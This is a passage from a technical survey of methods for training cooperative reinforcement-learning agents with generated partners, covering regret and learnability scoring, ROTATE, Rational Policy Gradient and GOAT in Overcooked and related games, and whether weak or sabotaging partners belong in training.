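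### Estimating regret

In 2024, Erlebach and Cook introduced RACCOON (Regret-based Adaptive Curricula for Cooperation), which uses regret to choose training partners. Ruhdorfer and colleagues describe it as one of the first methods to score the partners in a population and adapt the choice among them during training.

Any such method needs an estimate of the best response's return. Training a separate policy with each partner takes a lot of compute in a large population, and estimates that take less compute have their own problems.

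One option is to use the return that the partner earns with a copy of itself. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) estimates regret this way to generate difficult partners. The estimate works for partners that trained in self-play, but it can be badly wrong for partners with limited skills. For example, the server from the single-order kitchen serves soup but never cooks. Two servers together never serve anything, so the self-play return is 0. A beginner who cooks half the time succeeds with the server in half the episodes, so the estimated regret is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, while the true regret is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A trainer that relied on the estimate would never choose the server, although this partner gave the strongest learning signal of the five in that kitchen.

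Handshake saboteurs cause the opposite error. They do well with copies of themselves, so the estimate correctly puts their regret near the maximum, and the trainer keeps choosing them even though the student can hardly learn from them.

Another option is to replace the best response's return with the highest return the student has earned with the partner so far. For the six partners in the table, this estimate gives 0.5 each to the half-learned partner and the coin flip, and 0 to the other four. The student has never won with the handshake saboteur or the unlearned convention, so the estimate can't show that winning with them is possible. With the coin flip, the estimate wrongly assumes that a student that sometimes wins by luck could always win. As a result, using this estimate in the regret rule produces the same shares as the learnability rule.

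In 2024, Rutherford and colleagues found a larger mismatch in methods that choose training environments by estimated regret. The estimates correlated with the success rate rather than with regret, so agents spent a significant part of their training in environments they had already mastered. A similar estimate applied to partners would give extra episodes to the mastered partner, a mistake that all three scoring rules in the table avoid. The finding led Rutherford and colleagues to develop their own method, sampling for learnability.

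Regret can also depend on the combination of partner and environment. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives a table of regrets for several environments and co-players. Choosing the highest-regret environment and the highest-regret co-player separately gives a pair with a regret of 0.4, while another pair has a regret of 0.6. Similarly, a cook might work well with a clumsy partner in a wide kitchen and with a skilled partner in a narrow one, but get stuck with the clumsy partner in the narrow one. That work's method, MAESTRO, therefore keeps a separate list of high-regret environments for each co-player. MAESTRO is designed for competitive games, where sabotage is not a concern because every opponent is supposed to lower the student's return.

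### Unsupervised Partner Design

Ruhdorfer and colleagues ran the most detailed test of the learnability rule with partners. Their method, Unsupervised Partner Design, makes partners from the student itself rather than drawing them from a stored population.

It builds on a 2023 method called E3T, in which the partner is a mixture of the student's current policy and a policy that acts at random:

partner = ε · random + (1 − ε) · student.

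In E3T, the partner acts at random with probability ε at every step and otherwise does what the student would do in its place. With ε = 0 this is self-play, and with ε = 1 the partner is useless because it always acts at random. E3T uses a hand-chosen ε for each kitchen, 0.5 in four of the five standard Overcooked kitchens and 0 in the fifth, where each cook can reach only part of the equipment and neither can finish a soup alone.

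Ruhdorfer and colleagues changed the generator to draw a new ε between 0 and 1 for each partner, so that partners range from copies of the student to purely random players. They also bias the random part of some partners towards certain actions. For example, one partner may drift left and another may often stand still, as human players sometimes do.

The learnability rule then decides which partners the student trains with:

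1. The generator makes 8,192 partners.
2. The student plays ten episodes with each of them.
3. The algorithm computes the variance of the ten returns and keeps the 512 partners with the highest variance.
4. The student trains with these partners for four rounds of updates, after which the algorithm discards them and starts again.

The variance replaces p(1 − p) because Overcooked teams can serve any number of soups. For a given maximum return, the variance is highest when half of the episodes earn nothing and half earn the maximum.

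Ten episodes give only a rough estimate of the variance of a partner's returns. If the returns follow a bell curve, the standard error is 47% of the true variance. Keeping the top 512 out of 8,192 partners therefore favours those whose ten returns were widely spread by chance, as well as those that are informative. Some of the spread also comes from the partner's random moves, so the coin-flip problem remains.

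Scoring takes a lot of simulation too. If each scoring episode lasts the full 400 steps, one refresh takes about 33 million steps. The student trains in 512 kitchens at once, so four rounds of 400 steps take about 0.8 million. The algorithm would then simulate 40 times as many steps to choose the partners as to train the student. This hardly matters in Overcooked, where the simulator is so fast that a whole run takes minutes on one graphics processor, but it could matter a great deal for robots or language models.

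### How much the scoring adds

Ruhdorfer and colleagues tested their students with four to nine unfamiliar partners in each kitchen. These included competent but incompatible partners made with BRDiv, planning programs modelled on human habits, workers that did only part of the job, and partners that stood still or acted at random. The first version of the paper (2025) reports average returns of 40.4 for self-play, 45.2 for Fictitious Co-Play, 67.8 for MEP, 76.8 for E3T and 94.4 for Unsupervised Partner Design.

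The researchers also trained students without the scoring step, pairing them with partners straight from the generator. The table compares these students with E3T and the full method.

| Kitchen | E3T | Without scoring | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 101.3 | 106.9 | 108.1 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 127.9 | 164.0 | 181.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 58.4 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Counter Circuit | 55.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 |
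| Forced Coordination | 41.3 | 45.7 | 48.7 |
| Average | 76.8 | 90.0 | 94.4 |

The full method beats E3T by 17.6 points, of which the better generator accounts for 13.2 and scoring for 4.4. Removing the biased actions but keeping the scoring lowered performance by about 9 points, more than the 4.4 from scoring. Variety among the partners therefore mattered more than choosing which one to train with next.

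Almost four fifths of the gain from scoring comes from one kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages, where the difference was 17.4 points. The standard deviations there were 28.4 without scoring and 15.1 with it. If these describe the spread across the six training runs, the difference has a standard error of about 13 points and could easily be due to chance. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, scoring made practically no difference.

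The version that Ruhdorfer and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026 has similar results to the first version where the two can be compared. Their published code reproduces the ICML version's Coordination Ring score of 69.3, compared with 69.2 in the first version. The ICML abstract also lists Level-Based Foraging among the tests and describes the method's performance as consistently strong.

When the researchers paired partly trained students with 8,192 generated partners, most of the partners led to low returns that hardly varied. Only a few produced the intermediate returns that score highest, so the population was sparse by this measure. It is therefore surprising that choosing partners carefully worked only slightly better than drawing them at random.

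There are several possible reasons. The generator may provide much of the benefit by itself, as Ruhdorfer and colleagues suggest. Its partners are partly copies of the student, so they improve as the student does, and the random choice of ε always supplies some partners at a suitable level. Training may also have lasted long enough to make up for dilution. In that case, scoring partners would help the student learn faster without much affecting its final performance, and a comparison of final scores would miss most of the benefit. Finally, the variance may be too noisy a guide to the learning signal for careful selection to help much.

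Scoring also had little harm to prevent in this population. A mixture of the student and a random policy can be clumsy, but it doesn't recognise strangers or work against them. Ruhdorfer and colleagues report that their students rarely earned zero with any generated partner, except in kitchens where the cooks depend heavily on each other. The population had many weak partners and no deliberate saboteurs, so it could cause dilution but not much distortion. The small gain from scoring is therefore a reason to improve the generator first when partners are merely weak. It isn't evidence about whether scoring is worthwhile in a population made by adversarial diversity, where handshake saboteurs may well appear.

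The formula for the score seems to matter little. Ruhdorfer and colleagues compared the variance with two alternatives. One scores a partner by p(1 − p), where p is the share of returns above the median, and the other lowers the score of partners whose average return is far from the overall average. The plain variance did at least as well as both. A score that favoured high returns worked poorly because it selected near-copies of the student, which brought training back to self-play.

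Scoring had one useful side effect. Early in training, the selected partners tended to favour one direction, such as right, and later the opposite one. The researchers attribute this to the student getting used to partners who move one way, so that a partner who moves the other way makes the student's returns more variable and gets a higher score. Scoring thus pushed the student out of an arbitrary convention without the list of interchangeable parts that Other-Play needs.

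Twelve people also played 144 games with four of the agents in three kitchens. Teams with the Unsupervised Partner Design agent earned significantly more than teams with agents trained by self-play, MEP or E3T. Participants also rated it as more adaptive, more human-like and less frustrating. They did not play with the version without scoring, so the study supports the method as a whole and not the learnability rule in particular. The comparison with MEP is also harder to interpret, because only E3T and Unsupervised Partner Design included a component that predicts the partner's next action.

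### Choosing the kitchen as well

Selection seems to help more when many of the candidate training tasks are impossible. Ruhdorfer and colleagues extended their method to the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge, which generates kitchens at random, many of them impossible to work in. The algorithm scores each combination of kitchen and partner, then trains the student on the highest-scoring ones.

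Kitchens differ in how much reward they offer, so the researchers divide the variance by the square of the average return. This makes the scores comparable, but it also changes which combinations the rule prefers. For a task that succeeds or fails, the score becomes

p(1 − p)/p² = (1 − p)/p,

which no longer peaks at a success rate of one half. It equals 1 when p is 0.5, 9 when p is 0.1 and 19 when p is 0.05. The rule therefore prefers combinations in which the student almost always fails, as long as it succeeds at least once in the ten scoring episodes. This brings it closer to the lowest-return rule, though it still excludes combinations that never produce any reward if the trainer sets their score to zero.

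The method nevertheless did best in tests with unfamiliar partners in three small kitchens. It averaged 58.9 points, 18% more than the 49.9 averaged by a student that trained with random kitchens and random partners. Scoring partners in the standard kitchens gave a 5% improvement. One plausible reason for the difference is that random choice wastes far more episodes when many of the kitchens are impossible.

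Selecting only the kitchens by learnability worked worse than choosing both kitchens and partners at random. A student trained this way, with every partner mixed at a fixed ε of 0.5, averaged 44.0. Fixing ε removes the variety among partners as well as the scoring of them, so this result may again reflect the generator. The experiment did not include the condition that would separate these two effects, in which the trainer selects kitchens by learnability and draws varied partners at random.

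## Generating difficult partners that can still be worked with

Careful selection can't help much if the population contains no suitable partners. A trainer can instead generate new partners that exploit the student's current weaknesses, and train the student to cope with them. But the surest way for such a partner to lower the shared return is to stop cooperating, so three methods from 2025 restrict the search in different ways. ROTATE rewards partners for remaining competent, Rational Policy Gradient requires each partner to be a best response to some partner, and GOAT searches only among partners that a model of cooperative play can produce.

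### Why the search ends in sabotage

A small game from *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* shows the problem. The student picks A or B, the partner picks C, D or E, and both receive the points shown.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the student always picks A. If the generator minimises the student's return, the partner learns to pick E. The pair then loses a point whatever the student does, so the student learns nothing. A partner that picks D would be more useful, because the student earns 0 with it but could earn 1 by switching to B.

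Maximising regret (the gap between the best response's return and the student's) correctly selects D here. No policy can do better than −1 with E, so the regret with E is 0, while the regret with D is 1. But maximising regret can also favour poor partners. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a partner that plays X earns the team 5 points whatever the student does. A partner that plays Y earns the team 1 point if the student picks A and nothing if it picks B. Regret with the first partner is always 0, so the generator chooses the second, although every student earns less with it.

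In longer games, the generator can also raise regret with a handshake, as adversarial diversity does.

### ROTATE's bonus for competence

ROTATE alternates between making partners and training the student:

1. It freezes the student and trains a new partner from scratch, along with an approximate best response to that partner.
2. It adds the partner to a stored population.
3. It trains the student with partners drawn uniformly from the whole population, then starts again.

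The experiments ran for 20 or 30 rounds, depending on the task. Wang and colleagues chose uniform sampling because favouring the worst partners could waste training on conflicts of convention that no student can resolve.

The partner's score needs something to keep it competent. The simplest option is to add a bonus, weighted by λ, for the return with its best response:

score = regret + λ · J(partner, best response).

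Theorem 1 in the paper shows how large λ must be. Suppose the best possible team earns 10 points, the student can earn as little as 0 with the worst partner, and the designer wants every partner to earn at least 8 with its best response. If a new partner earns s with its best response and t with the student, its score is s − t + λs, or (1 + λ)s − t.

Some partner can earn 10 with its best response. Regret is never negative, so that partner scores at least 10λ, and the highest-scoring partner must do at least as well:

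(1 + λ)s − t ≥ 10λ.

Since t is at least 0, it follows that s ≥ 10λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the partner must earn at least 5 with its best response, with λ = 4 at least 8, and with λ = 9 at least 9. In general, a required return K needs

λ ≥ (K − worst)/(best − K),

which is (8 − 0)/(10 − 8) = 4 in the example. The theorem applies to a partner that achieves the highest possible score, which training can only approximate.

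### What competence from the start state misses

The theorem concerns games that the partner plays from the beginning with its best response, so it does not limit what the partner does in situations that arise only with the student.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a robot chef in a narrow kitchen. The robot cooks well, but if a teammate comes too close, it stops for the rest of the episode and blocks the way. The robot's best-response partner keeps its distance and never triggers the stop, so the robot passes the competence test. A student that comes too close even once gets no more soup. The robot may have learned to stop for safety, or because stopping raised the student's regret without lowering its own score. Wang and colleagues therefore apply the word "sabotage" to the training objective rather than the behaviour, because the behaviour could be the same in both cases.

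Raising λ doesn't solve the problem. In the earlier Overcooked example, with the student in place of the older policy, a partner that plays just like the student earns 200 with its best response and 200 with the student. A partner with a new way of dividing the work earns 180 and 60, and a handshake saboteur earns 195 and 0. With λ = 4, their scores are 800, 840 and 975. The saboteur does better than the partner with the new convention when paired with its best response and worse when paired with the student, so it scores higher at every λ, and no value of λ selects the new convention. Above λ = 39, the copy of the student scores highest.

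### Regret at every visited state

ROTATE's full objective measures regret in the middle of the game as well as at the start. During the partner's training, the student and the best response can replace each other partway through an episode:

| Who plays up to the switch | Who plays afterwards | Return the partner is trained for |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | Best response | High |
| Student | Student | Low |
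| Student | Best response | High |
| Best response | Student | Low |

In the earlier handshake example, the partner leaves a plate in an odd place for its teammate to pick up. In the third kind of episode, the student leaves the plate untouched and the best response takes over, so a partner that has stopped cooking loses points. In the fourth, the best response picks up the plate and the student takes over, so a completed handshake no longer proves that the partner is with its own teammate.

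The full score includes two bonuses based on the best response's return. The weight λ₁ applies to its return from states reached with the student, and λ₂ to its return from states reached with the best response itself. Without these bonuses, measuring regret in more places may not be enough. Suppose the student has ignored the plate but can still earn 120 points with a willing partner, while the best response could earn 150. If the partner stops cooking, both returns fall to 0.

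Sabotage raises regret at the start of the game by 120 points, because the student loses 120 and the best response loses nothing. It lowers regret at the untouched plate from 30 to 0. If the two situations count equally, sabotage still raises the partner's score. But with λ₁ = 4, the untouched plate contributes 5 × 150 − 120 = 630 points to that score, and sabotage would lose all of them to gain 120. In this example, sabotage lowers the score whenever λ₁ is above 0.6.

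Theorem 2 gives the corresponding guarantee. If Λ = λ₁ + λ₂, the best response's average return over the visited states is at least

Λ/(Λ + 2) · best + 2/(Λ + 2) · worst,

where "best" and "worst" are now averages over visited states too. With both weights at 4, a best of 10 and a worst of 0, the guarantee is again 8. But it covers an average, so a partner could still be impossible to work with in a few rare situations.

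Wang and colleagues tested the objective in a five-step game in which either player can end the episode at any step, with a one-point penalty. When they trained partners to maximise regret from the start state only, the last partner was almost certain to end the game in over a third of the 341 possible situations. With ROTATE, the probability was close to zero in all of them. Adding a bonus helped start-state regret much less than it helped the full version. With start-state regret, the average probability of sabotage was still 0.21 even at λ = 5, while the full version brought it to zero with λ₁ = 3 and λ₂ = 0.

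### ROTATE in Overcooked and Level-Based Foraging

The main experiments used five Overcooked kitchens and a version of Level-Based Foraging in which both agents must load every item together. The researchers tested each student with 9 to 13 unfamiliar partners, including self-play policies, BRDiv partners and hand-written programs. One comparison method, Minimax Return, works like ROTATE except that it trains each partner only to minimise the student's return. The table gives the percentage of food collected in the foraging game and the average return in the kitchens.

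| Task | ROTATE | CoMeDi | Fictitious Co-Play | Minimax Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | 89.5% | 85.8% | 77.9% | 19.0% |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 145.2 | 129.0 | 107.9 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 168.3 | 181.6 | 258.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 64.6 |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 111.6 | 78.3 | 77.9 |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 103.5 | 83.1 | 36.3 |

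ROTATE did best in every task except Asymmetric Advantages, though its lead over CoMeDi was small in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. Minimax Return did worst in the foraging game and Forced Coordination, where neither agent can score alone. It did best in Asymmetric Advantages because each cook has a complete kitchen, so a saboteur can't stop the student, who learns to do the whole job alone.

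Wang and colleagues then changed one part of ROTATE at a time, training each version three times. Start-state regret without a bonus did worse than ROTATE on every task except Asymmetric Advantages. Adding the bonus improved it on most tasks and narrowed the gap to ROTATE on four of the six. They conclude that the simpler bonus is enough to reduce sabotage in these benchmarks. The five-step game is therefore the best evidence that using regret at every visited state prevents sabotage, and the benefit is smaller in the larger games.

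Removing the stored population and training the student only with the newest partner lowered scores on every task except Asymmetric Advantages. The student may forget old conventions as it learns new ones, and the generator could then keep returning to the same conventions.

Higher bonuses made partners easier to work with, and the students earned more reward during training. But the students that did best with unfamiliar partners had trained with intermediate bonuses in three kitchens and with high ones in the other three tasks, so making partners easier to work with can make them less useful for training.

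The researchers also inspected the partners. In Counter Circuit they identified six conventions, such as passing onions across the counter or taking the left-hand path, and saw no blocking or hoarding. They tested for handshakes by replacing a growing share of the best response's actions with random ones. A handshake saboteur's return should drop sharply once random actions disrupt its signal. But the average return fell gradually, from 140.6 with no random actions to 136.0 with 20%, 102.3 with 50% and 16.3 with only random actions.

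In the foraging game, however, 2 of the 30 partners did nothing and earned zero with everyone. The guarantee should rule out such partners, so this was a failure of training. ROTATE's estimates of regret can also be far from accurate for individual partners. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, a separately trained best response earned 23 points more with one partner than ROTATE's own best response had. Regret in that kitchen typically peaked at 25 to 50 points. The errors largely cancelled out across the five partners tested.

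### Partners that are best responses to somebody

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* restricts the generator to rational partners. A partner is rational if it is a best response to at least one policy that its teammate could play. In the game with choices A to E, C is the best response to A, and D is the best response to B. E always loses a point, so it is never a best response and the rule excludes it.

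When the student always picks A, the worst rational partner picks D. The student can improve by picking B more often, and the worst rational partner then switches to C. The outcome is stable only when the student picks A and B equally often, which earns 0.5 on average with any rational partner.

It would be hard to check every candidate partner against every possible teammate. Rational Policy Gradient avoids this by giving the partner a training companion called a manipulator. The partner learns only to earn a high return with the manipulator, while the manipulator tries to turn it into a partner with whom the student does badly. An update has four steps:

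1. The partner plays with the manipulator, and the algorithm calculates how the partner would change to earn more with it.
2. A copy of the partner with that change plays with the student.
3. The algorithm calculates how the manipulator's play affected the partner's change, and adjusts the manipulator so that the next change will leave the student with a lower return.
4. The partner makes its real update, which only raises its return with the manipulator.

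Opponent shaping means adjusting one agent to influence how another learns. If the manipulator in the small game picks B 90% of the time, the partner earns 0.9 on average with D, 0.1 with C and −1 with E, so it learns to pick D. The manipulator can steer the partner between C and D, but it cannot make E worthwhile. The trainer discards the manipulator at the end.

The partner might behave erratically if it had never played with the student, and the manipulator could exploit that. The partner therefore also plays a small share of its training games with the student, and is trained to do well in them. If this share is too large, the manipulator loses its influence.

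### Why mixed-play is not always enough

ADVERSITY and CoMeDi discourage sabotage by making it hard for a policy to tell its own teammate from a stranger. This doesn't help if a policy can sabotage strangers without recognising them. The paper's example is a game with a single decision:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

There are two good conventions, A with C and B with E. Each earns 1, and mixing them earns 0. But adversarial diversity favors replacing C with D, because this lowers the self-play return by 0.1 and a cross-play return from 0 to −1. Confusing the policies about who they are playing with makes no difference, since there are no earlier moves to hide. The rationality rule excludes D because C earns more whether the teammate picks A or B.

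ROTATE can also choose D. If the student picks B and both bonus weights are 4, a partner that picks C scores 2 × 1 + 8 × 1 = 10, and one that picks D scores 2 × 1.9 + 8 × 0.9 = 11. This may do little harm, because the student's best response to both partners is A, so D trains the student to make the same choice as C does, with a bigger penalty for getting it wrong. But as with the rogues in the distortion example, a bigger penalty may lead a beginner to avoid a convention that it needs with other partners.

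### Rational partners in a kitchen and a coin game

The researchers tested the rule in Cramped Room by adding it to adversarial diversity and training two policies at a time.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity with Rational Policy Gradient | 240 | 240 |

When policies from the first two methods met a stranger, they stood in front of the plate dispenser, so that nobody could serve soup. This made the methods appear to have found incompatible conventions. The rational policies worked together perfectly, and the researchers concluded that this kitchen has very little genuine diversity.

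Another of their results complicates that conclusion. In the same kitchen, they used the method to attack a fixed self-play policy that earned 240 with itself, and found a rational partner with which it earned only 4.6. The fixed policy relied on both cooks circling clockwise, but the partner circled anticlockwise. So incompatible conventions do exist in Cramped Room, at least for a policy that can't adapt. The two rational policies may have earned 240 together because they had practised with each other in a small share of their training games.

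The researchers also used a game in which two agents collect red and green coins and earn a point if they meet with coins of the same colour. In this version, neither agent could see where the other was. The table compares students trained by different methods. The last two columns show how the students did with new partners trained with Rational Policy Gradient to exploit them.

| Student's training | Return in training | With a partner that minimises return | With a partner that maximises regret |
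|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, rational partners | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Regret-based | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Regret-based, rational partners | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

In plain adversarial training, the partner collected no coins and the student never earned anything. A second student, trained with rational partners, earned 0.65. These returns aren't directly comparable because the partners differed, but the other columns also show that the second student was better. It did fairly well with both kinds of partner, while the first could not score even with rational ones. The self-play student scored very well in training but had a serious weakness that only one of the two attacks exposed.

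### GOAT

In GOAT, the method from *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, the adversary does not train partners. The researchers recorded 100,000 games among policies from a maximum-entropy (MEP) population. They then trained a generative model to compress a player's behaviour in a game into a code of 16 numbers and reproduce the player's actions from that code. New codes produce new partners, some of which blend styles from the recorded games.

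GOAT then freezes the model. A small adversary network searches for codes whose partners cause the student high regret, and the student learns to play with those partners. GOAT estimates regret as the partner's return with a copy of itself minus its return with the student. Because the model is frozen, the adversary can choose difficult partners but can't train them to sabotage.

Freezing the model isn't enough by itself. When the adversary's objective was to minimise the student's return instead of maximising regret, it kept choosing from one region of codes, including one for a partner that stood in a corner. Students trained this way did worse when paired with a model of human play. When the objective was to maximise regret, the adversary moved from one group of codes to another, presumably because the student had learned to handle the earlier partners.

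Forty people then played Overcooked online with GOAT and five other agents, in random order. In Multi-Strategy Counter, a kitchen where the cooks can make soup from onions or tomatoes, teams with GOAT scored 38% more than teams with the previous best method, GAMMA. In Counter Circuit, GOAT was not significantly better than GAMMA or MEP, perhaps because all three were close to the highest possible score.

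GAMMA also trains with partners from a generative model but draws the codes at random, so the comparison suggests the search itself helps in the harder kitchen. The statistical tests may overstate the certainty. One comparison has a p-value below 10⁻¹⁷⁹, which is hard to explain with 40 people playing one round with each agent unless the test treated related measurements as independent.

### What the three methods require and allow

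No single experiment has compared all three methods. Their published scores come from different test partners, so their assumptions are easier to compare than their performance.

| | ROTATE | Rational Policy Gradient | GOAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on partners | Must do well on average with a best response in visited states | Must be a best response to some policy | Must resemble play in the model's data |
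| What the designer needs | A simulator in which players can switch mid-game | A way to calculate how one agent's play changes another's learning | A large record of varied, cooperative play |
| Main cost | A new partner and best response in every round | About six times the running time of self-play in the diversity experiments | Building the population and model, then about a day per student |
| What can get through | Wasteful choices such as D, and sabotage in rare states | Sabotage in states that the partner's own teammate never reaches | Any sabotage in the data |

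ROTATE's computation grows in proportion to the number of partners, while CoMeDi's grows with its square because CoMeDi compares each new partner with all the earlier ones. Switching players is harder when each sees only part of the game, because the replacement has no memory of what happened before. Wang and colleagues handled this in a foraging test by training a separate network to estimate the hidden parts of the game. The student then scored 0.89, compared with 0.75 when the agents had memories of their own.

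Rational Policy Gradient needs large batches because its estimates of the manipulator's influence are noisy, and there is no proof that it always produces rational partners. The rule also counts some saboteurs as rational. In the ten-pull lever game, for example, the handshake saboteur earns a perfect 10 with its own teammate, which makes it a best response to that teammate. Wang and colleagues make the same point in general terms. The training procedure is stricter than the rule, though, because it never rewards the partner itself for failing with the student.

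The partners GOAT can generate depend on the games its model was trained on. Its researchers describe it as incapable of sabotage by design, but the training recordings included games between different members of the population. If some members had been handshake saboteurs, the model could have learned both the handshake and the sabotage. The MEP population probably contained few saboteurs, but a population made by adversarial diversity would be a riskier source of training games.

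### Can the student learn from a rational partner?

A student that rarely tries the right actions can learn almost nothing from a rational or competent partner, even if another agent could work well with that partner. Suppose the student in the first game picks A 99% of the time and meets a partner that picks D. Switching to B would earn a full point, but the learning signal is only 0.99 × 0.01 × 1, or about 0.01.

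Regret-based training with rational partners trains a second learner alongside the student and favours partners with whom the second learner does better than the student. If the second learner succeeds, that shows a policy can learn to work with the partner through ordinary practice, though not that this student will. ROTATE's bonus has a similar purpose. It rewards the partner for leaving a way to succeed from the states the student reaches. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't prove that this helps the student learn, so the evidence for it comes from the experiments. Unlike the learnability rule, none of the three methods directly checks whether the student sometimes succeeds with a new partner.

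Another worry with GOAT is that the generator can't supply a kind of partner missing from its data. In a small test, the researchers trained a model on four policies, and it reproduced only those four. This limit keeps out sabotage, but it would also keep out an unfamiliar convention used in good faith. The researchers reply that a model trained on enough varied play can combine styles, and the results with people in Multi-Strategy Counter suggest that the combinations are useful. They acknowledge that the method depends heavily on the amount of data.

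More variety can also bring in weak partners. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) tested GAMMA and another method in a more demanding version of Overcooked. Both methods explore a wide range of generated partners. Many of these partners were ineffective or uncooperative, so the students received fewer rewards and became less skilled at the task than a simpler best-response agent. GOAT's search should avoid partners that fail even with copies of themselves, since their estimated regret is zero or less. But this also excludes useful specialists, like the server in the single-order kitchen.

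## Whether unhelpful partners belong in training

The generators in the previous section try to avoid partners that nobody could work with. A designer could instead add idle, faulty or hostile partners to the population on purpose. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. The deployed agent will meet such partners.
2. It will handle them well only if it has practised with something similar.
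3. The practice costs little in ordinary cooperation.

Opponents reply that ad hoc teamwork assumes teammates who act in good faith, that episodes with a hopeless partner are wasted, and that a student may learn to distrust everyone. The argument for including unhelpful partners holds up well for those who are slow, limited or lazy, but it is much weaker for saboteurs.

### Who the agent will meet

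Partners that try to cooperate but do it badly are easy to find. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 language models on small mazes. Two agents each saw about half of the maze and had to agree on every move. Most of the models could at least partly solve the mazes alone, but nearly all did worse when paired with a copy of themselves. In one conversation, an agent gave coordinates as row and column, and its copy read them as column and row. Agents from different companies have even less in common, and no one can force them all to use the same protocol.

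Hostile partners are harder to count. *Learning to Contest* gives the example of someone who upgrades one controller in a shared system to cut its own delays. That partner is selfish but doesn't want the system to fail. How often an agent meets real saboteurs probably depends on who can join the team. An agent that works with strangers online can't keep them out the way a warehouse owner who buys every robot can.

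The good-faith assumption doesn't settle the matter. It defines a research problem, but it doesn't tell a designer which partners will turn up.

### Whether the agent needs practice

A model that is good at a task may still be bad at handling a faulty colleague. In *Beyond Perfect Teammates*, Huang, Zhang et al. (2026) gave language models 1,000 decision problems whose facts were spread among several colleagues. In three versions of each problem, one colleague at first reported facts from the wrong context (such as April instead of March), left out a detail, or didn't reply. The model could always get the right information by asking again. The table shows the percentage of problems that four of the thirteen models each solved.

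| Model | Reliable colleagues | Wrong context | Missing detail | No first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3 | 74.1 | 88.5 | 99.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7 | 45.8 | 77.0 | 97.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6 | 14.5 | 73.8 | 89.3 |

A plausible wrong answer is harder to notice than silence. After a reply from the wrong context, Claude Opus 5 followed up in 90.8% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 46.6%. When the researchers told six models exactly what to ask, four came close to their usual accuracy, so those four mainly had trouble spotting the problem. The study tested models that were already trained, so it can't show whether practice with faulty partners explains why some did better.

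*NestRL* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a language-model agent with no training on the task. The agent did well when its partner could prepare every recipe and simply follow its lead, but struggled when it had to work out which recipes the partner could prepare.

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test of practice in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*. Their students played Overcooked, had a memory, and could tell the partner whether to prepare ingredients or serve soup. Partners differed in how long they had to wait between actions on each job. Students trained with varied partners did better with new partners than students trained with a single partner, and they gave each partner the job it was faster at. The researchers could also estimate a partner's speed from the student's memory, more accurately as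 the episode went on.

That information was much weaker when the student couldn't choose the partner's job, weaker even than in a student that had trained with one partner but could assign jobs. Training with varied partners is therefore not enough by itself to make a student learn about them.

In another experiment, the students saw only their own square of the kitchen and what they were holding. Their partners prepared ingredients with varying reliability, some acting almost entirely at random. Students trained with this range delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.08 for those without a memory. These students couldn't assign jobs to their partners, so direct control over the partner can't be essential. Both experiments would be explained by the more general condition that the partner's ability has to affect what the student should do.

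An agent can also learn what a partner can do without practising with a population. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) built an agent that guesses its partner's abilities, simulates how a team with those abilities would act, and compares the simulation with what happened. The agent needs only a few shared tasks, but it also needs a model for planning them. People often depart from the best plan, so the researchers had to compare their behaviour with several plausible plans.

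This method assumes that the partner shares the goal, so a partner that refuses to carry a box looks just like one that can't lift it. The difference may not matter for dividing up the work, but it does if the partner also undoes what the agent has done.

### When a better response exists

A partner is worth practising with if the student can find a response that improves the result. Whether it can depends on the task as well as the partner.

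| Partner | Possible response | When practice is wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Take over the jobs it can't do | The student can't do them either |
| Idle | Do the whole task alone | The task needs two workers |
| Free-riding | Do its share, or make free-riding less profitable | Neither response improves the student's return |
| Constant saboteur | Protect the work or leave | The task fails whatever the student does |

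An idle cook is a useful training partner in a kitchen where one cook can make soup alone, but not in Forced Coordination, where each cook can reach only part of the equipment. A saboteur can also be useful if the agent can call a supervisor and save part of the reward, because the agent then benefits from learning when to call. Without such an option, a partner that always ruins the task wastes episodes and can push an agent early in training towards working alone. With handshake saboteurs, a better response does exist, but the agent is unlikely to find it.

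### Partners that avoid part of the kitchen

Limited partners have the strongest evidence in their favour. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, train partners to complete the task while avoiding a chosen state, such as a cook standing in a certain place. A partner loses points as it approaches that state:

partner's reward = task reward − α/(distance from the state + a small constant).

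The partner still tries to serve soup, so it finds another route or another way to share the work. The student trains half the time with copies of itself and half with these partners. It receives the normal reward and isn't told what its partner is avoiding.

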